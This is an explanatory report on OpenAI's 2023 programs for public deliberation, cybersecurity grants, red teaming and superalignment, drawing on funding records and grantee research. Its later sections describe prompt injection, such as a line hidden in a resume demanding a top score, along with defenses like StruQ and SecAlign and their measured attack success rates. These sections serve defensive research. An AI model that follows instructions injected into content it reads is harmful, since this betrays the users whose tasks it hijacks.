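# OpenAI's 2023 Grant Programs and Red Teaming Network

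## OpenAI in 2023 and the four programs

OpenAI is an American developer of artificial intelligence (AI), best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. Between May and December 2023, it opened four programs to people outside its staff. Democratic Inputs to AI paid teams to try out public discussions about how AI systems should behave. The Cybersecurity Grant Program funded work on defending computer systems with AI. OpenAI recruited outside experts through the Red Teaming Network for red teaming, which means probing a system for harmful behavior or weaknesses so that its developer can fix them. Superalignment Fast Grants paid for research on how to control AI systems much smarter than people.

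The "alignment" in "Superalignment" means making an AI system act as its developers, users or the public intend. Those groups may want different things, so the question of whose intentions count is as much a part of the subject as the engineering. Some of the support came as credits for OpenAI's API (application programming interface), which lets other people's software send requests to its models. The credits are prepaid use of the models, given in place of cash. A $10,000 credit may cost OpenAI less than $10,000 to honor, because its face value is based on what OpenAI charges for the computing, not what the computing costs.

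### A charity in control of a company

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and partners including Elon Musk started OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab (Fortune, 2023). Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

Building such systems took more money than donors would give, so in March 2019 OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" company underneath the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed limit, and everything above it would go to the nonprofit. For the first round of investors, the limit was 100 times the investment. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and those directors could not vote on decisions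 where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

*The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, 2024) describes OpenAI's chain of control in 2023 from a nonprofit lawyer's point of view. The nonprofit owned a small entity, OpenAI GP LLC, and through it ran the companies that held the investors' and employees' money. Microsoft had a minority share in one of those companies. The nonprofit had legal control, but nearly all the staff, products and revenue were in the companies below it. The nonprofit itself had two employees in 2023, according to OpenAI's annual tax filing (Form 990) for that year.

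OpenAI's *Our structure* describes a reorganization, announced on October 28, 2025, that changed this arrangement. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the company became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. The foundation kept control and took a 26% stake in ordinary shares, which don't have the old profit caps.

Outsiders can check more about a program's funding if OpenAI's nonprofit paid for it than if the company did. A US charity has to publish its Form 990, which lists each American organization that received more than $5,000 and the amount, while a private company has no such duty. The nonprofit's directors must also spend its funds on a charitable purpose. The company had agreed to put the mission first, but it also had products to sell and benefited financially when outside testers found faults before release. A budget of $1 million was nearly a fifth of the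 nonprofit's 2023 revenue of $5.4 million, but very little to the company. In its announcements, OpenAI named the nonprofit as the payer only for Democratic Inputs.

### The year in dates

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the chatbot began 2023 with what Fortune (2024) called "skyrocketing popularity". *OpenAI*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, puts the company's annualized revenue at $200 million in 2022 and $2 billion in 2023.

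On May 16 Altman, the chief executive, testified before a Senate subcommittee and presented OpenAI's structure as a safeguard. He pointed to the nonprofit's full control, the directors' duty to the mission, the board's independent majority and the caps on profit, and said that OpenAI had reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former employees opposing a later plan to restructure OpenAI, quotes the testimony at length. OpenAI opened Democratic Inputs on May 25 and the Cybersecurity Grant Program on June 1.

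On July 21 OpenAI and six other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. One was to have people inside and outside the company test AI systems before release. The Red Teaming Network followed on September 19.

The structure that Altman had described to the Senate was tested on November 17, when the nonprofit's board dismissed him. Almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit, and Aprill and colleagues point out that many of them stood to gain from a company worth a reported $80 billion to $90 billion. The nonprofit's tax filing lists Emmett Shear as chief executive from November 19 to November 29, and Altman again from November 29. Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley left the board that day, and Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers joined it. Aprill and colleagues thought the old directors seemed worried that they could no longer supervise the chief executive and,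 if so, were doing their legal duty.

OpenAI opened Superalignment Fast Grants on December 14, about two weeks after the new board took over. The company credited Sutskever, who was no longer on the board, as a contributor.

OpenAI's documented motives are those it gave in its own announcements. *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) argues that "no single individual, company, or even country" should dictate how AI behaves. With the cybersecurity grants, OpenAI wanted defenders to benefit from AI before attackers did. For red teaming, it wanted a standing group of experts it could call on throughout a model's development, instead of the one-off arrangements it had previously made before major releases. *Superalignment Fast Grants* starts from the belief that superintelligence could arrive within ten years. Current training methods depend on people judging a model's output, and people cannot reliably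 judge, say, a million lines of code they do not understand.

These reasons fit the way OpenAI designed the programs, but they are the company's own account. Such programs can also earn goodwill with legislators, attract recruits and bring in expert testing at a modest price. It is unclear whether any of these benefits influenced OpenAI. OpenAI was already using outside testers before it promised the White House that it would do so, though it may have opened the testing network two months later to help keep that promise.

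### Earlier outreach

OpenAI's red teaming began with its own staff and later included outside experts for particular models, including the image generator DALL·E 2 and the language model GPT-4. According to OpenAI, these experts helped it list risks in particular fields and test new systems for harmful capabilities. People whom OpenAI had not picked as testers could take part through two other channels. The Researcher Access Program gave credits to researchers who studied the responsible deployment of AI and its risks. Evals, a public collection of test templates that OpenAI released alongside GPT-4, let anyone write and share a test.

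On April 11, 2023, six weeks before Democratic Inputs, OpenAI (2023) announced a bug bounty, a standing offer of cash to anyone who reports a security flaw. Rewards ranged from $200 for minor findings to $20,000 for exceptional ones, and the bounty platform Bugcrowd handled the reports and payments.

The nonprofit had already sponsored a study of basic income and run an educational program called OpenAI Scholars. Its grants were small by 2022, when they totaled $363,333.

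The Red Teaming Network made OpenAI's existing red teaming a regular arrangement. The bounty paid people to report holes in OpenAI's defenses, and the cybersecurity grants went further by paying people to build defenses. Democratic Inputs differed most from the earlier channels, none of which asked members of the public what a model ought to do.

### The sums, set against revenue

| Program | Opened | Announced sum | Purpose |
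|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic Inputs to AI | May 25, 2023 | $1 million (ten grants of $100,000) | Experiments in public deliberation on rules for AI behavior |
| Cybersecurity Grant Program | June 1, 2023 | $1 million in cash, API credits or equivalents | AI for defensive security |
| Red Teaming Network | September 19, 2023 | No total; payment for work on projects | Expert testing of OpenAI's models |
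| Superalignment Fast Grants | December 14, 2023 | $10 million, in partnership with Eric Schmidt | Research on aligning superhuman AI |

The three announced sums add up to $12 million. The best revenue figure from OpenAI itself is in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, where its chief financial officer, Friar (2026), gives $2 billion of annual recurring revenue for 2023. Annual recurring revenue is roughly what a company would earn in twelve months if it kept selling at the current rate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, dates the $2 billion rate to the end of 2023. Sales grew steeply during the year, so actual revenue for 2023 must have been lower. Soon after Altman's return, Parr, in *You Can Separate a For-Profit Company From a Nonprofit*, put the rate at more than $1 billion a year.

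$12 million is 0.6% of $2 billion in annual revenue, or a little over two days of sales. If annual revenue is $1 billion, it is 1.2%, or a little over four days. The two $1 million programs from May and June together equal about nine hours of sales at $2 billion a year.

These ratios could be too high or too low. Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was a partner in the largest program, and OpenAI did not state how the two would split the $10 million. Credits may also cost OpenAI less than their face value. However, the $12 million excludes everything OpenAI paid its red teamers, and revenue overstates the money OpenAI had available because the company spends heavily on computing. Still, no plausible correction would make the announced sums a large part of OpenAI's budget.

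### Grants in the nonprofit's tax filings

OpenAI reported that its nonprofit paid $2,641,712 in grants in 2023. Seven American organizations received between $100,000 and $110,000 each, $748,000 in total, under labels that match Democratic Inputs, such as "Democratic AI Inputs Grant" and "Democratic Fine-tuning Grant". They were AI to Benefit People, Energize AI, Harvard, the Institute for Meaning Alignment, the University of Illinois Foundation, the University of Michigan and the University of Washington. An unnamed individual in East Asia received $38,046 under the program's name, which brings the labeled total to $786,046.

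Other payments probably belong to the program too. Four grants to unnamed organizations in Europe and East Asia, worth $288,000 in total, are labeled only "AI Research". But in its note on how it monitors foreign grants, OpenAI describes their purpose as experiments in a democratic process for setting AI's rules. One unnamed American individual received $106,000 for "Research Grants for AI Systems", the same size as the labeled grants. If all of these count, the nonprofit paid $1,180,046, 18% more than the $1 million it had announced.

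The rest of the 2023 money went to three organizations. New York University received $395,000 for work on ethics and journalism, and Duke University and the Center for AI Safety received $333,333 each for research on AI morality and AI safety.

OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 lists $7,610,333 in total grants, up from the year before. Fourteen entries, totaling $4,927,000, are labeled "Superalignment Research Grant". Carnegie Mellon and the University of California, Berkeley, received the most, at $950,000 each. The smallest entry, for $102,000, is one of two for the University of Michigan. The filing does not mention the other programs.

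That is just under half of the announced $10 million. The nonprofit reported no grants over $5,000 to individuals or to foreign recipients in 2024, although the program was open to individual researchers. Schmidt or the company may have paid the rest directly, the nonprofit may have paid some of it after 2024, or the full amount may never have been paid. Money from Schmidt might explain why contributions to the nonprofit rose from $1,611 in 2022 to $5,023,159 in 2023. OpenAI reported no gifts from its own companies, so this money came from outside. However, the public copy of the filing withholds the donor's identity, and nothing in it ties the gift to Schmidt or to any program.

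Neither year's filing has an entry for cybersecurity grants or red teaming. The filings list the other two programs separately, though one of them imperfectly. The closest mention is in the 2023 filing, where OpenAI credits its for-profit companies with "over $15M" in grants and API credits to nonprofits, social benefit organizations and research. If that figure includes the nonprofit's own grants, more than $12 million of it came from the companies. OpenAI gives no breakdown, but the figure may include cybersecurity grants. It may also include pay for red teamers, though OpenAI could just as well have recorded that as an ordinary business expense.

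### Four questions for each program

The programs differ too much for a single measure of success, but the same four questions apply to each.

1. What did OpenAI promise? The announcements and application terms answer this, including what OpenAI chose not to promise.
2. What did OpenAI or its partners pay? For the two programs in the tax filings there are figures, if incomplete ones. For the other two the evidence has to come from OpenAI's later statements and from the recipients.
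3. What did the participants and OpenAI publish? Grantees can release reports, code and papers. Red teamers usually work under confidentiality agreements, so the public depends on what OpenAI chooses to release about their findings.
4. What changed at OpenAI? This is the hardest to establish, because a company can fund research on a problem and then make a change that it would have made anyway. The best evidence is a specific rule, safeguard or release decision that OpenAI itself traces to the work.

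The fourth question matters more for some programs than for others. Red teaming has largely failed if it doesn't change the model. An alignment grant can succeed without affecting OpenAI at all if other researchers use its results. Democratic Inputs is harder to classify because OpenAI presented it both as research into methods, open to everyone, and as a first step toward public influence over its own systems.

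## Democratic Inputs to AI: grants for public deliberation on AI behavior

OpenAI used the Democratic Inputs grants more to fund better ways of consulting the public than to collect the public's answers. It asked applicants for processes in which a broadly representative group exchanges opinions, deliberates and then decides by a transparent method. Deliberation is structured discussion in which participants weigh arguments before they decide or vote.

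The idea grew out of talks with the makers of Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote on each other's. According to Perrigo in *Inside OpenAI's Plan to Make AI More 'Democratic'*, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba met Colin Megill of Polis in early May 2023 and asked for his help. In November 2023, Altman told Perrigo that AI had made "mass-scale direct democracy" possible because it could chat with everybody and learn what they wanted.

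### Terms and teams

Anyone could apply, with or without a background in AI or social science. In return for the $100,000, each recipient had to build a prototype, try it on at least 500 people, publish a report by October 20, 2023, and release the code under an open-source license. The results would not bind OpenAI, "at least for now".

OpenAI suggested eight policy questions, including "In which cases, if any, should AI assistants offer emotional support to individuals?" and "How should AI assistants respond to questions about public figure viewpoints?" Teams could also write their own. All eight were about model behavior, so that OpenAI could compare versions of a model with and without a recommended rule. OpenAI acknowledged that the public might also deliberate on AI's economic impact or on who should share in the benefits, but left those subjects out of the grants.

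OpenAI received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries, according to its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). A committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts chose ten teams, whose members came from 12 countries.

| Project | Team | What it tried |
|---|---|---|
| Case Law for AI Policy | University of Washington | Guiding a model with a collection of cases instead of general principles |
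| Collective Dialogues | Remesh | Turning AI-assisted group discussion into written policy |
| Deliberation at Scale | Common Ground (now Dembrane) | Video calls in small groups with an AI facilitator |
| Democratic Fine-Tuning | Meaning Alignment Institute | Chatbot interviews about the values behind people's opinions |
| Aligned | Energize AI | Rating proposed guidelines in the manner of Twitter's Community Notes |
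| Generative Social Choice | Harvard | Condensing free-text opinions into a few representative statements |
| Inclusive AI | University of Illinois | AI- and blockchain-assisted deliberation with underserved groups |
| Making AI Transparent and Accountable | Rappler, a Philippine news outlet | Online focus groups with AI moderators alongside in-person ones with human moderators |
| Ubuntu-AI | University of Michigan | Paying African artists whose work trains a model |
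| Recursive Public | vTaiwan and Chatham House | Repeated rounds of discussion, with AI grouping related statements |

Moats and Ganguly (2024) point out in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?* that most of these were variations on Polis. Participants wrote statements, other participants voted on them, and software looked for agreement. Moats and Ganguly attribute the similarity to OpenAI's call, which favored processes that could run online with large numbers of people.

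The Washington team was an exception. It doubted that either people or models can reliably apply a general principle, so it asked participants to choose between answers to a specific situation, such as a guest who won't leave an apartment. An AI then varied details such as the state or the length of the stay to build a collection of decided cases. The Meaning Alignment Institute still used general values but tried to find the ones behind political slogans. Its chatbot pressed people on why they favored a course of action, and the team compiled the answers into a "moral graph" of the values that participants thought wisest. The institute's *OpenAI x DFT* reports a first trial with 500 Americans on divisive topics, such as how a chatbot should answer someone asking for advice about an abortion.

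### Collective Dialogues: from discussion to policy

*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes a process meant to produce rules that people on opposing sides would accept. The researchers ran it three times with Americans, on medical advice, wars and conflicts, and vaccines.

1. Between 250 and 300 people learned about the issue on Remesh, a platform for text-based group discussion. They answered open questions and voted on each other's answers. Nobody could read hundreds of answers, so software estimated how each person would have voted on the rest.
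2. Software picked out the answers with the broadest support across demographic groups. GPT-4 turned them into draft clauses, and the facilitators chose which to keep.
3. Experts such as doctors and United Nations staff suggested corrections.
4. A second group of 250 to 300 people commented on the draft and gave reasons for and against it, and the facilitators revised it.
5. Another 1,000 people read the final policy along with those reasons, then voted on each clause and on the whole.

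The second step uses "bridging", which ranks an answer by its support in the group that likes it least. For example, two of the answers about vaccines each had 55% support overall. One told the AI to give all available information and refer people to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but only 46% of people under 34 agreed with it. The other told the AI to admit that there is a debate and set out the arguments. Its lowest support in the age, religion and gender groups shown was 51%, so it ranks higher by this measure.

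Each run took about two weeks and cost $9,500 to $12,000 in recruitment. The resulting rules were short and readable. Under one, assistants should not suggest that a user may be dying, except when urging the user to call emergency services. Under another, they should trust medical journals over pharmaceutical companies when the two disagree.

Overall support was 75% for the medical policy, 81% for the one on wars and 78% for the one on vaccines. All three had at least 72% support among Democrats, Independents and Republicans alike.

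That is a striking result for vaccines, but the process makes high support likely. The second step removes most answers that divide the public, so the final vote is on those that remain. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't settle a question that has to be decided without consensus. They also found that support for a policy rose after people had rated its clauses one by one. They take this as evidence of deliberation, though people who have just approved most of the clauses may also find it awkward to reject the whole policy. The votes measured approval of written rules, not of a model that follows them.

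### Generative Social Choice: a guarantee for like-minded groups

The Harvard project, described in *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023), produced a set of statements rather than a single position that everyone could accept, so that groups with different views could each find a statement that represented theirs. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, usually starts from a fixed list of options. Fish and colleagues instead used a language model to write new options and predict how each participant would rate them.

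Their guarantee works like seats in a proportional election. If *n* people share *k* statements, a group of *n/k* like-minded people is large enough to claim one. With 100 people and five statements, that is a group of 20. If all 20 would rate some possible statement at least 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, at least one of them must be assigned a statement that he or she rates 3 or higher. This must hold for every such group, possible statement and rating level.

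Each statement must also represent the same number of people, in this case 20. Fish and colleagues added this rule because an older version of the guarantee allowed lopsided results. If three people choose three statements and two of the people agree with each other, under the older version those two could share one statement while the third person got two. They call their version "balanced justified representation".

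The procedure that meets this standard has five rounds. In the first, the model writes the statement that best satisfies some group of 20 people, as measured by its 20th-highest rating. The 20 people who rate it highest then count as represented and leave the pool. The model repeats this with the remaining 80, and so on.

To see why this works, consider the first round in which any member of the like-minded group of 20 leaves. All 20 were still in the pool when that round began, so the model could have written the statement that they all rate at least 3. The statement it chose must therefore have a 20th-highest rating of at least 3. This means everyone who left in that round, including the member of the group, rates their statement 3 or higher.

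The guarantee covers only one member of each group, and it assumes a perfect model. Fish and colleagues tested the model's predictions against 600 real ratings. The predictions were usually within one step of the actual rating, though they tended toward the middle of the scale. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes the method as the only one of its kind so far with provable guarantees of representation.

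Fish and colleagues ran their pilot on November 1 and 2, 2023. They asked 100 US residents how far chatbots should adapt to their users, and used their process to condense the answers into five statements. A second sample of 100 people then rated the statements. Of these, 75 said the statement assigned to them captured their opinion "perfectly", and another 18 said "mostly".

The pilot was an easy test, however, because the participants largely agreed. Four of the five statements were about privacy and control over one's data, and the fifth was about truthfulness. The privacy theme seems to have come from the participants rather than the model, since 61 of the first 100 people had raised privacy or data security in their own words. But a single good statement about privacy might have satisfied many of the same people, so the pilot provides little evidence of how well the method would serve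 a divided public.

### Problems the teams ran into

Many teams found that opinions changed often, even from day to day. A company that wanted to follow public opinion would have to ask repeatedly, or look for values that change more slowly. Participants in Collective Dialogues seem to have anticipated this, since on average 85% of them backed a clause calling for regular updates to the policy.

The samples were a more serious problem. Some teams found that people they recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others, and that the optimists were more supportive of how models behave. Collective Dialogues and Generative Social Choice both recruited through Prolific, an online service that supplies research participants, and balanced their samples by traits such as age, gender and race. That does not correct for attitudes to AI, so their high approval figures may be somewhat inflated.

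People with poor internet access were hard to reach, and the tools worked badly for some of those who did take part. Rappler's team had trouble transcribing discussions in Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon because speech recognition tools such as OpenAI's Whisper work less well in Philippine languages than in English.

Majorities could also override people with strong views. Every Collective Dialogues session included a few participants who thought it wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions, whatever the reason, and their view lost each time. The Illinois team tested voting methods that let people spread tokens across several statements to show how strongly they felt, and participants saw these methods as fairer and more democratic.

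### What OpenAI did next

On January 16, 2024, OpenAI announced a Collective Alignment team to build a system for collecting public input and using it to shape the company's models. The team would also run pilots with the grantees' prototypes. Its two members when VentureBeat interviewed them for *Is OpenAI's moonshot to integrate democracy into AI tech more than PR?* were researcher Tyna Eloundou and product manager Teddy Lee. They accepted that the effort might be a "moonshot".

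Moats and Ganguly interviewed or exchanged emails with members of six grantee teams. They heard that OpenAI had not tried to steer the projects and had invited some teams to collaborate afterward. But many of these members also felt that OpenAI was not very interested in the results, and some suspected that it already had a plan.

The largest known follow-up concerned the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and the company published a fuller exercise in August 2025. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a sample of about 1,000 people who could read English and lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States.

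Participants, who did not read the Model Spec, each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their rankings. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. The model and the participants agreed about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

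The 80% figure depends on the model's reading of the Model Spec, which leaves much open to interpretation. OpenAI notes that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its rankings too. That could make the Model Spec look closer to public opinion than its text is.

OpenAI's researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes. In the other, a model drafted changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, and it adopted some, postponed others and rejected some. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI changed its guidance on political content, declined to allow political content tailored to particular audiences, and postponed allowing erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI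 lists mass manipulation and targeted political persuasion among the risks that reviewers weighed. Participants had little reason to consider these risks because they judged one answer at a time.

The participants had real influence, since OpenAI traced particular changes to what they had said. But they did not deliberate, because they gave their views alone and OpenAI never showed them the final proposals. OpenAI's account of the method also does not mention any of the ten prototypes it had funded.

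*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026) released a dataset from the same research, with about 15,000 criteria for good and bad answers to 986 prompts. Participants wrote some of the criteria and rated others. In a follow-up with 982 people, answers that scored higher on these criteria won a little over 60% of individual comparisons, against 50% by chance. The data help outsiders see why people disagree. Hitzig and colleagues stress that the criteria are the participants' views and not OpenAI's.

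*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) indicates that OpenAI was still investing in collective alignment in March 2026, but does not specify whether the Collective Alignment team still existed as a separate group. Eloundou, at least, had worked on both the 2025 exercise and CoVal.

### Who sets the questions and who decides

The political scientist Henry Farrell objected to the program from the start. In Programmable Mutter's *There's a model for democratizing AI*, he argues that OpenAI wanted democratic legitimacy without giving the public any authority. In his view, the public could advise on awkward questions that OpenAI would rather not answer itself, while OpenAI kept control of everything that affected its profits. Moats and Ganguly quote Marci Harris of the civic technology group POPVOX, who called such non-binding exercises "market research".

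Others use the term "participation washing" for consultation that makes a company look accountable and helps it avoid real regulation. OpenAI had itself named this danger and asked applicants to guard against it. It also described the grants as a first step and its efforts as "complements rather than substitutes" for government regulation. That defense is reasonable for a $1 million pilot, since binding a company to the output of untested prototypes would have been reckless. It is weaker for the 2025 exercise, in which OpenAI still made every final decision.

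Democracy Technologies' *Open AI's grant for deliberative processes* raises a concern about conflict of interest. Few people would trust an oil company to fund the process that regulates oil, even if the company stayed out of the discussions, because it could still choose the questions. OpenAI's list of questions left out the subjects on which it faced the most criticism, including transparency, copyright in training data and the use of resources. The article wrongly gives the size of the grants as $10,000 each, but this does not affect its argument. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue more broadly that companies may keep contentious matters off the agenda, intentionally or not. They want outsiders to be able to organize, get independent information and challenge decisions, as well as take part in consultations.

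The agenda was not completely closed, since teams could write their own questions. Ubuntu-AI worked on how to credit and pay artists, an issue closely related to the copyright dispute. But it did this on its own platform, and the program did not require OpenAI to treat artists the same way.

Moats and Ganguly mainly criticize OpenAI for assuming that a good process must work for very large numbers of people and one general-purpose model, which pushed most teams toward short principles and votes. Moats and Ganguly instead held a small discussion with teachers in Kolkata and had them use ChatGPT to write quiz questions. They expected complaints about Western examples, but the teachers worried more that ChatGPT would write similar quizzes for schools across the country, so that students could predict the questions. The discussion shows what people may bring up when nobody has chosen the problem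 for them, but one informal group recruited through personal contacts can't show that a large survey would miss such a concern.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) provides a more precise way to describe how much power a company hands over, using "Democracy Levels" from 0 to 5. Konya and Ovadya worked on both this framework and Collective Dialogues, so they have an interest in companies adopting such processes, but critics can use the scale as easily as supporters.

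| Level | Who holds the power |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company decides alone. |
| 1 | The public advises, when the company asks and on questions it chooses. |
| 2 | The public's decision takes effect unless the company vetoes or amends it under rules set in advance. |
| 3 | The public's decision binds the company, if it is feasible. |
| 4 | Binding public decisions start automatically under agreed conditions. |
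| 5 | The public also controls when and how such decisions happen. |

Ovadya and colleagues place Meta's Community Forums on AI at level 1. They say Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, in which about 1,000 Americans helped write principles for a model, was arguably a move from level 0 to level 1. They don't rate OpenAI, but by their definitions the 2025 exercise was also level 1, because OpenAI chose the prompts, interpreted the answers and decided what to change. To reach level 2, OpenAI would have had to publish the grounds for a veto before it saw the results.

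Even level 5 might not satisfy Farrell, because the scale measures power that a company agrees to give up. Farrell's model for democratizing AI is the 2023 Hollywood actors' strike, in which a union forced the studios to accept limits on AI copies of performers. Ovadya and colleagues agree that outside pressure is necessary and call government action crucial. They argue that companies also need their own democratic processes, because companies know more about their systems than regulators do and can act faster.

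## The Cybersecurity Grant Program and the Red Teaming Network

OpenAI's two security programs of 2023 relied on specialists, unlike Democratic Inputs, which consulted the public. OpenAI wanted the cybersecurity grantees to publish their work but the red teamers to keep theirs confidential.

### Terms of the cybersecurity grants

OpenAI offered its $1 million in increments of $10,000, as cash, API credits or an equivalent, and considered applications as they came in. It strongly preferred practical tools and methods, and it would not fund offensive projects. It wanted to help defenders first, measure how good AI models are at security work, and raise the level of discussion about AI and security.

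OpenAI argued that defenders' ability to cooperate is worth more than the advantage commonly attributed to attackers, who need to succeed only once while defenders must succeed every time. In keeping with this, it required grantees to license or distribute their work for the greatest public benefit. Its suggested projects included automatically repairing software flaws, building decoy systems that mislead intruders, and helping developers move code into programming languages that prevent common memory errors.

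Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program terms* (2023), applicants kept the intellectual property in their proposals but were not allowed to submit confidential information. They could not sell credits or exchange them for cash. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program application*, an undated form from a later round, adds that OpenAI may develop or fund a similar idea independently. Such a clause protects a funder from accusations of stealing ideas, but it matters more to applicants here because OpenAI now sells its own security products.

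### Who received them

OpenAI's *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2024) reports more than 600 applications by June 2024 and describes eight recipients.

| Recipient | Work |
|---|---|
| David Wagner's lab, University of California, Berkeley | Defending language models against prompt injection |
| Coguard, a company | Finding mistakes in how people configure software |
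| Mithril Security, a company | Running models so that even administrators cannot see users' data |
| Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, an individual | Training and free AI tools for investigators, journalists and students |
| Adam Breuer's lab, Dartmouth | Stopping attackers from reconstructing a model's private training data |
| Boston University | Improving how well models find and fix flaws in code |
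| Alvaro Cardenas's group, University of California, Santa Cruz | AI agents that respond to network intruders on their own |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | Automating decisions in red teaming and in hacking exercises |

The MIT researchers studied how well AI agents find vulnerabilities in controlled exercises. Attackers would want the same skill, which shows how hard it is to separate defense from offense. OpenAI evidently counted such work as defensive.

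By March 2025, OpenAI had reviewed over 1,000 applications and funded 28 projects, or fewer than 3%, according to its *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025). OpenAI did not name the other 20 projects or say how much it had paid. If the 28 shared exactly $1 million, the average grant was about $36,000, roughly a third of a Democratic Inputs grant.

Some of the results are public, such as Mithril's code and a paper on its design. But OpenAI's two updates mostly describe what grantees planned to do, so the best evidence of what the grants achieved is in the grantees' own publications.

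### StruQ: separating instructions from data

Wagner's lab worked on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads so that the model follows them instead of the user's. For example, a recruiter's software may send a model an instruction to score a resume, followed by the resume's text. If the applicant has hidden a line in the resume asking for the top score, the model may follow it.

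*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to a design flaw also found in early telephone networks, which carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices. A caller with a toy whistle of the right pitch could make free calls. Telephone companies fixed this by moving the signals to a separate channel. Language models have the same flaw because an application usually joins its developer's instruction and the outside text into one string.

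StruQ, short for "structured queries", gives a model two channels in two steps.

1. A program in front of the model puts the instruction and the outside text into separate sections. It marks the sections with reserved symbols that the model never receives from ordinary text, and it deletes any imitation of them from the outside text.
2. The researchers train the model to obey only the instruction section. They leave half of the training examples unchanged. In the others, wherever there is a data section, they add a second instruction to it, and the correct answer ignores that instruction.

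The added instructions come from the same collection as the genuine ones, so the model can't learn to spot an injection by its subject or tone and has to rely on where the instruction appears.

Chen and colleagues tested StruQ on two small open models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B. They counted an attack as successful if it made the model print a particular phrase.

| Strongest attack of each kind | Llama, undefended | Llama with StruQ | Mistral, undefended | Mistral with StruQ |
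|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 96% | 1% | 96% | 2% |
| Written and refined by another language model | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| Computed from the model's internal workings | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

StruQ protected against handwritten attacks far better than simply warning the model. One strong attack on Llama still succeeded 83% of the time with a warning before the outside text, and 39% of the time with a reminder after it. StruQ also had little effect on answer quality. In an automated comparison with a reference model, Llama's answers won 67.6% of the time with StruQ and 67.2% without it, while Mistral's rate fell from 80.0% to 78.7%.

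The attacks in the last row succeeded more than half the time even with StruQ. They require access to the model's internals and take over 100 times as much computing as handwritten ones, so few attackers could use them against a company's private model. Chen and colleagues still count them as a worst-case failure and do not call StruQ fully secure. StruQ also doesn't suit chatbots, whose users are unlikely to label which parts of their messages are instructions.

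Chen and colleagues thank OpenAI as one of nine sources of support but don't name the grant program. OpenAI's support probably came from that program, judging by the company's description of the lab's project.

It is harder to tell whether the research changed OpenAI's models. Several months after the first version of StruQ, Wallace and colleagues introduced an "instruction hierarchy", which ranks instructions from the system, the user and outside tools by how far the model should trust them. Chen and colleagues regard it as a generalization of their idea and note that OpenAI used it in GPT-4o mini. OpenAI has said that it was working with Wagner's lab to make models more trustworthy. That makes some influence plausible, but two groups working on the same problem could also have reached similar answers independently.

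### Prompt injection in 2026

Unlike its predecessor StruQ, *SecAlign* (2024) trains the model on pairs of answers, teaching it to prefer the one that follows the genuine instruction over the one that follows the injected instruction. This cut the success rate of the strongest handwritten attack on Llama-7B from 75% to zero. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) reports that SecAlign stopped nearly all the computed attacks that had defeated StruQ, then breaks defenses of this type with attacks tailored to the model's architecture.

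*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) found another gap when it tested Meta-SecAlign-70B, a large model trained in this way, on 2,002 simulated tasks. The training reduced the success rate of immediate injections from 18.7% to zero, but 11.8% of injections designed to take effect later in a conversation still worked. By then, the planted instruction was part of the conversation's history, and the model no longer treated it as untrusted. In August 2026, Wagner, Chen and two colleagues released a further defense, SecOPD, which *CoDeL* (2026) cites.

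OpenAI has reported much better figures for its own models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) puts resistance to injections hidden in outside content at 99.79%, up from 96.23%. The failure rate fell about 18-fold, to roughly one attempt in 480. That is real progress, but attackers can automate and repeat their attempts. OpenAI used GPT-Red, its automated attacker, both in training Astra and in this test, so the result may overstate the model's resistance to unfamiliar attacks. OpenAI had an outside firm, Gray Swan, run separate tests.

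*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026), from a Google DeepMind team, helps explain why prompt injection persists even though models have nearly reached the maximum score on some standard tests. More capable models also write more complex attacks. The paper concludes that prompt injection is "quite far from solved" and recommends several layers of defense instead of training alone.

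### From small grants to subsidized access

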